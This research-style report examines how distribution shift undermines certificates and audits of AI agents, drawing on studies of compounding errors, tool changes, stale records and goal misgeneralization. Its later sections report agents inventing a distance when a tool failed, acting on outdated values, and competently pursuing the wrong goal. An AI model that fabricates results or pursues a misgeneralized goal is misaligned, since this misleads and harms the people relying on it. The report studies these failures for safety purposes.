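# Distribution shift as a failure mode of certified AI agents

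## What a certificate covers and how conditions shift

Distribution shift is a difference in how often situations and outcomes occur between an AI system's training or testing and its use. It becomes a safety problem when someone approves a system based on tests and then relies on it under other conditions. Suppose a company wants an AI program to book trips for its staff. Testers give it several hundred requests, check that it picks fares within the travel policy and asks a manager before spending above a limit, and approve it. A month later, an airline cancels a flight and offers a voucher on its website. The button that accepts the voucher also gives up the traveller's right to a cash refund. The program, which was never tested on such a page, presses the button, and the company loses the refund.

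The case is invented, but the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) describes AI programs that already book travel, compare prices and complete purchases for people.

A program like this one is an *agent*, an AI system that chooses a sequence of actions, each of which affects what it observes next. Self-driving cars are agents, as are language models that work through websites and other software. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from traditional software, which cannot adapt to a loosely worded task. They count the model and its supporting parts, such as memory, as the agent, and the tools it calls and the people and programs it deals with as its environment. They also define an *agent instance* as the copy that runs for one user, with its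 own history and tools. Two employees using the same approved agent may therefore have instances that behave differently.

In this report, a *certificate* is any documented claim, backed by tests, proof or audit, that a system meets a stated standard under stated conditions. The *certified conditions* are the inputs, tasks, tools, permissions and surroundings that the evidence covers. For the booking agent, they include the kinds of trip in the test requests, the airline websites as they looked that month, and the spending limit. They don't include voucher pages, because no tester thought of them.

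Engineers of self-driving vehicles write conditions down in a more disciplined way, using an *operational design domain* (ODD), which lists the conditions in which the makers of an automated system intend it to work. For a driverless taxi, the list might name road types, a mapped part of a city, a speed range, kinds of weather and hours of the day. The ODD can differ from the certified conditions. For example, if designers include heavy rain in the ODD after testing the car in only a few storms, they have little evidence that it works in heavy rain.

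### Four kinds of certificate

Certificates differ in what their issuers assert. A *statistical bound* is a claim, based on a sample of trials, that the failure rate is below some figure with a stated confidence, as long as later cases come from the same source as the trials. A *formal proof* is a mathematical argument that a property holds for every input in a defined set, for instance that no payment above the limit leaves the booking software. The proof is only as reliable as the mathematical description of the software and its surroundings. A *regulator's approval* is legal permission to use a product within a stated scope, given by an authority that has accepted the manufacturer's evidence. A *release audit* is the developer's own record of what it tested before launch and its judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. AI companies usually publish theirs as "system cards".

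Release audits exist for general language-model agents, but coverage is thin. Staufer, Feng and colleagues' *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had system cards for the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and only three agents had documented third-party testing. The index drew on public documents and correspondence with developers, so unpublished tests would not appear in its counts. Company-level standards such as SOC 2, which concerns data security, were much more common, but they give a customer little information about what an agent will do on an unfamiliar web page.

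Private certifiers now offer an outside counterpart to the release audit. The best documented is AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, accredited external auditors assess an agent's controls, AIUC runs recurring technical tests, and AIUC then issues the certificate. CFO Dive reported that the accounting firm KPMG obtained one for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff by voice to collect their expertise. The agent underwent more than 900 tests for invented answers, unsafe content and *prompt injection* (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads), and KPMG said they found no critical or major vulnerability. The coding companies Cursor and Lovable also hold AIUC-1 certificates. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*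 (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that the American accountants' body AICPA had joined AIUC to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents.

The value of such a certificate is still an open question. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes the scheme as mostly a claim that has yet to earn credibility through scrutiny. Aisha Tahirkheli, the KPMG principal responsible for the firm's AI design and use in the United States, told CFO Dive that certification is evidence of rigour but gives no immunity from risk. AIUC, which discloses its commercial interest, distinguishes *certification*, which is conformity with a list of criteria, from *assurance*, which is an assessment of whether the controls suit a particular deployment and work there. It says neither guarantees safety.

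Regulators' approvals are further along for vehicles than for language-model agents. In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft requires manufacturers to define the ODD and present a *safety case*, an argument with evidence that they have validated the system for its intended scope. Tuan and Sanyal write in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) that software in aircraft, cars and medical devices has long had standards for verification before use, but that nothing comparable yet exists for business agents in regulated industries. AIUC-1 is a private, voluntary scheme, so it does not contradict them. Vietnam's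 2025 AI law, however, classes AI in financial services as high-risk, with compliance due in September 2027.

Formal proofs about the conduct of a whole general-purpose agent remain proposals, for reasons Tuan and Sanyal explain. Existing proofs about neural networks concern the robustness of a single network, whereas a bank, for example, would want a proof that its agent never approves a loan beyond the applicant's permitted debt. Model checking, a technique that searches every path a system can take, needs exact rules for how one state leads to the next, and language-model agents have none. Anyone can compute a statistical bound for an agent on a fixed set of test tasks, but bounding what the agent will do in open-ended use is harder, and Chan and colleagues doubt that a useful bound is available on whether an agent will *ever* break a safety rule.

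### Proposals for agent certificates

Chan and colleagues propose an infrastructure for making, verifying and revoking certificates that accompany an agent, modeled on the certificates browsers check before trusting a website. A user, a company that deploys the agent or an outside auditor would make a claim about the agent, and anyone about to deal with it could verify the claim and check that it applies to that agent. The claims might cover which tools the agent can access, how capable it is after any modifications, how much autonomy its users have authorized, and how it handles sensitive information. An airline's system could then refuse a booking agent that lacked a given safeguard.

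They warn that some properties may be impossible to verify, in which case a certificate creates a false sense of security, and that certifiers may be incompetent or captured by the firms they certify. Their example is TRUSTe, which certified the privacy policies of websites and often did not carry out the checks it advertised. One study they cite found that websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it.

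Other proposals tie the certificate more closely to a setting. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) suggests an "autonomy certificate", in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The levels are defined by the user's role, from operator at the lowest through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the highest. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act through their users' accounts, proposes certifying agents task by task, so that permission to organize travel options would not include permission to buy or cancel.

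Tuan and Sanyal go furthest towards a formal definition. Their "agent operational envelope" has five parts:

- Π, the permissions: the actions that the agent may take
- Σ, the domain: the subjects on which it may reason
- Φ, the safety properties: conditions that must hold throughout every run
- Γ, the governance rules: the regulations that bind its decisions
- Λ, the autonomy level, from suggesting actions for a human to approve (L0) to acting alone and reporting afterwards (L3)

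The worked example is an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag a transaction, file two kinds of official report and escalate a case, but it may not approve loans or execute trades. Its domain is anti-money-laundering law, identity checks and sanctions. Under one safety property, it must not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious-activity report. Its governance rules are named American regulations. Its autonomy level is L2, so it may act within its bounds but must escalate when unsure. A run stays inside the envelope if, at every step *i*, the action a_i is in the permitted set Π, the subject of the situation s_i is within the domain Σ, and every safety property in Φ and governance rule in Γ holds.

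The voucher case shows how much depends on Φ and Γ. An envelope for the booking agent would let it press buttons on airline websites, and a cancelled flight is clearly within the travel domain. Unless someone had written a property such as "never give up a refund without asking", the agent would comply with the envelope at every step, including the costly click.

A "Trust Certificate" would record the envelope, the test scenarios, the results, a verdict and a date, and a cryptographic signature would tie them to one version of the agent. An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios would be approved, one that passes between 80% and 95% would need a human reviewer's consent, and one that scores lower would not be used. Much of this is still at the design stage. Tuan and Sanyal also want the scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations. Their pilot study graded sets of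 test scenarios but did not certify any agents, and the best method of writing scenarios covered an average of 48.3% of a 125-item checklist. Each set held only 30 scenarios, so larger sets might cover more. Still, an agent could pass every test in such a set while about half of the checklist went untested.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

A pass rate is an average over the cases that testers chose, but cases arrive in different proportions when the agent is in use. Let *x* be what the agent faces at some moment, including the request, the fares on the screen and the traveller's dates, and let *y* be the right response, which is to book, ask a manager, or refuse the request as fraudulent. Distribution shift means that P(x, y), the probability of meeting that pair in testing, differs from Q(x, y), the probability of meeting it in use.

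The joint probability splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each situation x occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability that response y is the right one in situation x. Their product can also be written as P(y) P(x|y), where P(y) is how often each response is the right one and P(x|y) is the distribution of situations that call for response y. The named kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

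- **Covariate shift:** Q(x) differs from P(x), while Q(y|x) = P(y|x). Staff who mostly booked direct flights start asking for multi-city trips, and the right way to handle each request is what it always was.
- **Label shift:** Q(y) differs from P(y), while Q(x|y) = P(x|y). Criminals send the agent more fraudulent requests, which look just like earlier fraudulent requests.
- **Concept shift:** Q(y|x) differs from P(y|x). The company lowers its spending limit, so a fare that the agent used to book at once now needs a manager's approval.

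A change in the mix of requests can lower an agent's accuracy even if it handles each kind of request as well as before. Suppose an agent handles 99% of direct flights and 80% of multi-city trips correctly, and the test requests were 95% direct flights and 5% multi-city trips. Its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80, or about 98%. If half of the requests in use are multi-city trips, accuracy drops to 89.5%, and the failure rate rises more than fivefold.

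Label shift is harder to notice because no single request reveals it. Suppose that a last-minute change of the traveller's name appears in half of fraudulent requests and in 1% of genuine ones. When one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, a request with such a change has about a 5% chance of being fraud, and the agent can reasonably go ahead. When one in 50 is fraudulent, the same request has about a 50% chance of being fraud, so a cut-off that the testers tuned on the old proportions is now badly wrong.

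Whether a change counts as concept shift depends on what the analyst includes in *x*. If the agent reads the current travel policy before each booking, the new limit is part of *x*, and the change is a covariate shift that a capable model may well handle. If the limit appears only in old examples or instructions, the change is a concept shift, because the same input calls for different answers on different dates, and more skill at the old task cannot help.

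The voucher page is an extreme case of covariate shift, since P(x) was zero for such pages and Q(x) is not. It is also an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input, one that is unlike the reference data by some stated measure. The tests provide no direct evidence about such pages, so anyone who expects the agent to cope is relying on its ability to generalize.

### What can change around an agent

Q changes when the world or the agent's users change. The world usually changes without notice. Airlines redesign their websites, fares jump, staff go on strike, and attackers learn new tricks. The users change when, for example, an agent tested on one department's routine trips is given to the whole company or to customers in another country.

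If the developer replaces the agent's model, the old results apply to a different system, even if P and Q match perfectly. Few developers control the model their agent runs on. Almost all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, most of them under another company's brand, and nine let the customer choose among providers. AIUC's list of changes that should trigger a new review of an approval includes changes to the model's version, fine-tuning and safety settings, and to the agent's prompts, data sources and memory.

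Tools and permissions belong on that list too. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that gains a tool for altering a database, which creates many more situations where it should ask its user before acting. Twenty of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index support the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting outside tools to an agent, so adding a tool that testers never saw may only require changing a setting.

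Conditions can also shift with the place of deployment. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent that screens new customers at a Vietnamese commercial bank in "shadow mode", alongside the real process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list, because a badly configured rule for writing names in Latin letters dropped the accents and other marks from Vietnamese names. A test set of names without such marks would not have exposed the fault.

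No single party sees all of these changes. In their study of HubSpot's agent-building platform, Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use an agent, while customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. AIUC concludes that assessing the model alone cannot establish whether a configured deployment is under proper control. AIUC sells assessments of deployments, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Staufer and colleagues, who do not sell such assessments, also argue that safety-relevant behaviour comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model.

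### Whether the edge is sharp

A certificate can set a clear boundary on an agent's permissions. The agent either can issue a payment or it cannot, and ordinary software can enforce the rule. The situations a certificate covers have no such clear boundary, because a new case, such as a cancelled flight with a voucher offer, can resemble the tested bookings in some respects and differ in others.

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argued that performance also changes gradually as conditions shift. Critics had long called neural networks brittle, meaning that they work very well within their design conditions but fail as soon as they leave them. Lohn took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and degraded them in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked-out patches, each at ten strengths. Five image classifiers then labelled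 the results without any retraining. The accuracy curves differed in shape and steepness, but the classifiers kept part of their accuracy on pictures far more degraded than the clean ones they had learned from. Under one type of blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off far above chance.

Published results for a speech recognizer, Deep Speech 2, supported the same conclusion. It got 3% to 4% of words wrong on recordings of people reading from a newspaper, 23% on Indian-accented English and 22% on real recordings with background noise. Human transcribers got 22% wrong on the accented speech and 12% on the noisy speech. Lohn therefore proposed replacing the boundary with grades: in-distribution, near-distribution, somewhat out-of-distribution (OOD), far OOD and very far OOD. A certifier would estimate how often a system will encounter each grade and set a tolerable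 failure rate for each.

These numbers are out of date because they come from mid-2010s models that each made one isolated judgement at a time. The argument also has a limit that still applies to newer models. Average accuracy over 1,000 pictures can fall gradually even though the answer for each picture flips from right to wrong at a definite point. Gradual decline is therefore more reassuring to an insurer with a large fleet of agents than to a company whose only agent has just reached the voucher page.

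In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid raise the further objection that people write an ODD in human terms, such as fog, darkness or road markings, while a neural network receives arrays of numbers and may respond to features that no human would think to list. In one of their examples, an image-recognition system labelled street art on a building as a bus. A manufacturer can state the temperature range in which a component works and fit a sensor to check it, but nobody can fit a sensor for murals that a particular network will mistake for buses. They argue that longer lists and more training data close some gaps but leave the mismatch in place and may produce false confidence.

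Lohn's own results partly support them. Two of the five classifiers stayed fairly accurate when images were made darker or brighter. A third did badly under that change but handled noise comparatively well. All five lost more accuracy when many small patches of an image were blocked than when one large patch covering the same area was. A person would list "poor light" as one condition, but how far it was from familiar conditions differed for each network.

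Ryan and McDermid propose keeping the human list for design, then probing the trained network to find the domain in which it actually works and adding safeguards where the two differ. Their position paper reports no experiments, and they say they do not know how feasible the probing is. They also note that each round of retraining can change the network's real domain, so the safeguards may need revising each time.

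## How errors grow when an agent acts under changed conditions

When an image classifier mislabels a photograph, the mistake does not affect which photograph comes next, so a tester can multiply the error rate by the number of photographs to get the expected number of mistakes. An agent's actions, however, help determine what it observes next. When the booking agent presses the voucher button, the airline's website takes it to a page of voucher terms, and then to a form for paying with the voucher. Testers did not show the agent those pages either, so it is more likely to make mistakes on them than on the pages in its test requests.

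How often each situation occurs in use, Q(x), depends partly on what the agent does. An agent can therefore cause a distribution shift by making a mistake, even if the outside world has not changed since the tests. If the outside world has changed, a first mistake is more likely, and the shift it causes adds to the one already present. These are failures of competence, unlike those in which a capable agent pursues the wrong aim.

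### Why costs can grow with the square of the run length

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much errors can grow when an agent learns by imitation. Such an agent uses records of an expert, such as a person steering a car in a racing game, to learn to predict the expert's action in each situation. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats each recorded situation as independent of the others.

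Suppose that the trained agent disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into. A run lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If the agent only ever met the expert's kind of situation, its mistakes would cost about εT over the run. The guarantee that Ross and Bagnell proved is much weaker. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

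J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

where J(π) is the expected total cost of a run by the agent and J(π*) that of a run by the expert. On some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of T, so nobody can improve the bound without assuming more about the task.

The square arises because the first error can happen at any of T steps, and up to T steps can then go wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the agent never recovers from its first error. That error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the agent loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total.

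Take a run of 50 steps with a 1% chance of a first error at each step. If errors are independent, the agent gets 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 steps wrong on average. If every step from the first error on is wrong, the average is

Σ 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1) × (51 − t), summed from t = 1 to 50, ≈ 10.9

or about 22 times as many. Both agents complete the same share of runs without any error, 0.99^50 or about 61%. They differ in their bad runs. The first agent makes about 1.3 errors in a run that contains any, while the second loses about 28 of its 50 steps. A tester who recorded only whether each run was perfect would give both agents the same score.

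The gap widens in longer runs. Over 100 steps, the independent errors double to 1, while the lost agent's wrong steps rise to about 37. This quadratic growth cannot continue indefinitely, because a run of T steps can have at most T wrong steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* therefore gives the bound as T or εT², whichever is smaller.

The assumption that an agent gets completely lost is extreme, but errors can do nearly as much damage under milder assumptions. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. The program receives the correct previous item during training but uses its own previous prediction once deployed. For 50 items and a 1% error rate, their formula gives about 9.4 expected mistakes.

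The ε in the theorem is the agent's error rate in the expert's situations. A tester who gives the agent correct histories and checks its next action measures this ε, which may greatly understate how badly the agent performs over a whole run. To measure that, the tester has to let the agent continue after its mistakes.

### Training on the states the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert first performs the task, and the agent learns from the recordings. Then the agent performs the task, and the expert marks the right action for each situation the agent reached, including those it reached by mistake. The developers add these cases to the data, retrain the agent on the full set and repeat the process. After several rounds, the training data include the situations that the agent's own errors produce.

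After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the agent itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always repair a wrong click within three steps, then u is at most 3, and a 1% error rate adds at most about 1.5 steps to a 50-step run. If a wrong click permanently forfeits a refund, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. DAgger therefore helps most where mistakes are reversible. It beat earlier methods in two video games, Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros., but it needs an expert available to judge the situations the agent reaches.

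*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) suggests that plain imitation is less fragile than the T² bound implies. The paper analyses behaviour cloning with *logarithmic loss*, which penalizes the agent more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. It assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the agent applies one rule at every step, and that the expert's rule is among those the agent can learn. For a given number of demonstrations, the agent's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to T. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall, as a share of the total reward, did not grow with longer runs. When the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall can again grow with T².

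This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, who took the error rate per step as given and asked how much harm it could do, whereas Foster and colleagues asked how many demonstrations an agent needs to keep the harm small. All these guarantees assume that the agent works in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. If an airline redesigns its website, an agent trained with DAgger has practised recovering from mistakes only on the old one.

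### Language models and their own earlier mistakes

Language models can also compound errors because they read their own earlier output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But the best model tested, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, reached turn 15 without an error in fewer than half of its attempts.

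To find out why, the researchers edited the models' histories so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. With a correct history, models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, but they too got worse as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

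Qwen3 models that reason in writing before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is encouraging for agents that reason before they act, but errors in this task were easy to correct because a model could recompute the running total from the list of words. Reasoning cannot undo some actions, such as giving up a refund.

Sinha and colleagues also stress that, because errors compound, a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks feasible. If accuracy per step is a constant p, an agent has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without an error. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. However, the formula assumes that the agent doesn't correct itself and that errors are independent, whereas self-conditioning makes errors depend on earlier ones.

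Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, showed that a single wrong value can persist over many steps. Qwen3-8B, run without written reasoning, processed a ledger one record at a time and numbered each record, making no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of the model's past answers so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and had not corrected it 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

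A harmless-looking change in the input was also enough to cause the first error in this small model. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in every run and rarely recovered, because the model's own history sustained the error.

### When requests, tools and replies change

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of outside changes in OpenAgent, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their test environment imitates a map service with 12 tools. One tool finds a place's coordinates from its name, another finds its name from a telephone number, and others calculate distances or ticket prices. A question can require up to six steps. For example, to locate a place from its telephone number, the agent must look up the name and then the coordinates.

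The researchers trained two agents from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 6,050 samples for training and kept 880 others for evaluation. The first agent learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, which means imitating written examples of successful runs. The second learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempted the tasks itself and received a reward for correct answers in the right format.

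The researchers then changed the users' requests, the tools, the tools' replies, or all three at once by moving the task from maps to medical registration. The table shows the percentage of questions each agent answered correctly at the end of training. For random tool names, empty replies, replies that name a replacement, and the tool with a new purpose, they altered one of three tools at a time, and the figures are averages.

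| Condition | Supervised agent | Reinforcement-learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Request reworded vaguely or indirectly | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Request surrounded by irrelevant text | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Tool's name replaced by a random code | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar tool name given a new purpose | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Order of lookups reversed | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Tool returns an empty reply | 55.2 | 62.5 |
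| Tool's reply names a replacement tool | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Task moved to medical registration | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The agent trained with reinforcement learning was more robust than the supervised agent under most changes to tools and replies, and it performed well in the new domain. It did worse when requests changed. Irrelevant text around the request lowered its score by 30 percentage points, compared with 7 for the supervised agent, so it scored lower than the supervised agent despite having scored higher under familiar conditions.

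Lv and colleagues use the term *symbolic anchoring* for choosing a tool by its familiar name while ignoring its description. In one test, they kept the distance tool's name but rewrote its description to say that the tool always returned a fixed figure for Beijing to Shanghai and was only for checking connections. In one run, an agent called the tool anyway and reported the fixed figure as the distance between two other places. The supervised agent was more prone to this error, but the reinforcement-learned agent made it too.

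Both agents did badly when the order of lookups changed. In training, for instance, a tool took a telephone number and returned a name, but its replacement in the test took a name and returned a telephone number. The new documentation explained this, but both agents often planned their calls as if the order had not changed.

*Boundary blindness* is the failure to recognize that a task cannot be done. When the distance tool returned a message that it was unavailable and no other tool could replace it, the supervised agent invented a distance in one run. The reinforcement-learned agent noted the problem, then proposed to assume 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise" and answered with that figure. In other runs it correctly declined. Lv and colleagues attribute the invented distances to training in which every question had an answer. The supervised agent had seen only successful runs,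 and the reinforcement-learned agent had never been rewarded for stopping.

They also argue that robustness declines as training continues, but their results only partly support this. For instance, the supervised agent's accuracy with reversed lookups rose from 13% after 400 training steps to 40% after 800.

The proposed fix, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, adds disturbed examples to the supervised agent's training data, where they make up 30% by default. Some examples contain an unexpected reply followed by a sensible recovery, some contain a fatal error followed by a refusal, and some have reworded tool names and descriptions. After the full 800 training steps, the standard agent lost about half of its normal accuracy in a test with a misleading tool name, while the agent trained with the fix lost 4%. Refusals after a fatal error rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. Training with only the recovery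 examples left refusals below 2%, so learning to work around errors does not teach an agent when to give up.

These gains are real but limited. The fix widens the range of conditions familiar to the agent, but it may do little for kinds of change left out of training. The researchers generated the training disturbances without using the test's specific variations, but both training and testing include redirected tools and fatal errors as categories. It is also unclear whether the fix helps with reversed lookups, because the figures reported for them match those reported separately for the move to medical registration.

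These percentages come from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which answered only 29% of the questions correctly before this training and then learned from examples of one narrow kind of task. Today's leading models have seen far more varied tools and error messages, so the percentages are not estimates of their failure rates. Lv and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated part of the study with a live driving-distance service, so the artificial environment probably didn't cause them. But they used the same training methods there, so the check gives no information about larger models. The explanation for boundary blindness is more likely to apply to larger models, since a larger model rewarded only for finished tasks also has no incentive to stop.

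### When a record changes after the agent has read it

Larger models can also fail when the tools and the request are familiar. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on information that goes out of date during a task. An agent reads a value, the value changes without notice, and the agent then has to act. Computer-security researchers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use.

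In the first task, the agent used mail, a calendar and a booking portal to book a suitable clinic appointment. The portal showed the location of a session, then changed it once the agent had seen it and moved on to the booking form. The agent could go back to the original page at any time. Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 16 bookings under three conditions, with at most 48 actions for each:

- With no extra information on the confirmation page, it succeeded in 0 of 16.
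- With a reminder to verify the session and a link to its record, it succeeded in 2 of 16.
- With the same reminder and link plus the current location, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

Showing the location still had a statistically significant advantage over giving only the reminder after correction for all 12 main tests in the paper. With the reminder alone, the agent followed the link in one of 16 runs. Going back to check would also have used some of the agent's limited actions, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole page design, including the effort it saves.

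The second task was to approve insurance claims. The correct payment was the amount claimed minus the deductible, or the policy's current limit if that was lower. Suppose a customer claims $900 with a $100 deductible. Under a limit of $1,000 the right payment is $800, but if the limit drops to $600 while the agent is working, the right payment is $600. Without help, Opus 5 reopened the policy after the change and approved the correct amount in all 10 cases. Claude Sonnet 5 approved the correct amount in 1 of 10 cases without help and used the old limit in the other nine. When the approval page showed the current policy again, Sonnet 5 succeeded in 9 of 10.

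Sonnet's improvement was significant in the preregistered test (p = 0.008), but not after correction for all 12 tests (p = 0.078). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 0 to 5 out of 10 in the same task, but with so few cases the difference was not significant.

Whether a model catches an outdated value depends on the task. Without help, Opus 5 caught every change in the insurance task and none in the clinic task. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this difference. The insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, which gives an agent a reason to check the policy again, and the clinic instructions contained nothing similar. Wording cannot be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 5 received the same insurance instructions and reopened the policy in only one of its 10 unaided runs. The tasks also differed in their pages, calculations and action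 limits, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

In the condition without extra information, the agent had no sign that anything had moved, so it would be unfair to call the clinic failures careless. A human clerk who had just read the page might not have reread it either. Still, the booking would have sent a patient to the wrong place. In the terms of the previous section, the right answer had changed, but the information the agent saw had not. Displaying the current location added the change to *x*, the input on which the agent acts.

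Kadu and colleagues checked carefully that the agents themselves caused the failures. Before the runs, they used scripted programs to confirm that each change happened at the right moment and left the task solvable. Afterwards, a second program recomputed the results from saved records and agreed with the original grading in all 51 clinic runs that counted, though it could not independently check whether the appointments fitted the calendar. The grading system was less reliable at detecting deliberate corruption. It accepted as clean 12 of 39 damaged records produced by an outside AI agent, although the researchers dispute some of the verdicts that agent expected.

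The study covers two tasks in a simulated workplace, with one run per case and condition, so its success rates are not estimates for real clinics or insurers. It does show how much an approval can depend on a detail of the page. An auditor who tested Opus 5 with the current location displayed would have seen it succeed in 15 of 16 runs. If the clinic later removed that line and kept the reminder, the model, its instructions and its permissions would not have changed since the audit. Under comparable conditions in the study, Opus 5 succeeded in 2 of 16 runs.

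## When an agent stays capable but acts wrongly

Most of the agents in the previous section failed because they could no longer do the task properly. They lost count, planned lookups in the wrong order or acted on an outdated record. An agent can also remain capable in new conditions but do the wrong thing. The booking agent may book nothing if a redesigned website confuses it, but if it can still navigate the site and has learned to favour expensive fares, it will book many of them.

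*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that lost its competence under one change and stayed capable but acted wrongly under another. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in an order it did not know at the start, gaining points for each correct visit and losing points for each wrong one. During part of its training, a bot that knew the order went ahead of it, and the agent learned to follow. When the researchers later turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered skilfully around obstacles, but it followed the bot and kept losing points, even though it could observe each loss. An agent moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

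The upside-down view caused a *capability failure*. Following the wrong guide is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

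Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places and ran the agent without further training. It still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The researchers could also produce a capability failure in the same game by changing the contrast of the picture.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. A crude program that only moves or jumps to the right got it 55.50% of the time by bumping into it, so the agent's score is weak evidence of even partial success. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own version, and the agent's score hardly changed.

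The training reward could not have exposed the problem. Let R be the intended reward, for getting the coin, and R′ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. Let E be the training levels, E′ the levels with moved coins, and π the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Armstrong and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization amounts to this:

- On E, π ≈ the best policy for R′ ≈ the best policy for R.
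- On E′, π ≈ the best policy for R′, which differs from the best policy for R.

On the training levels, an agent that aims for the coin always gets the same reward as one that aims for the right-hand end, so another million levels of the same kind would not distinguish them. Which aim the agent learns then depends on which is easier to learn, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that "move right" was easier.

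The agent pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. The original 100,000 levels varied in layout, enemies and obstacles, but none of that variation distinguished R from R′. A large set of test cases can likewise fail to show which goal an agent is pursuing if one feature never varies.

The two aims do not have to match perfectly in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned points for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. When only the proportions changed, to twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

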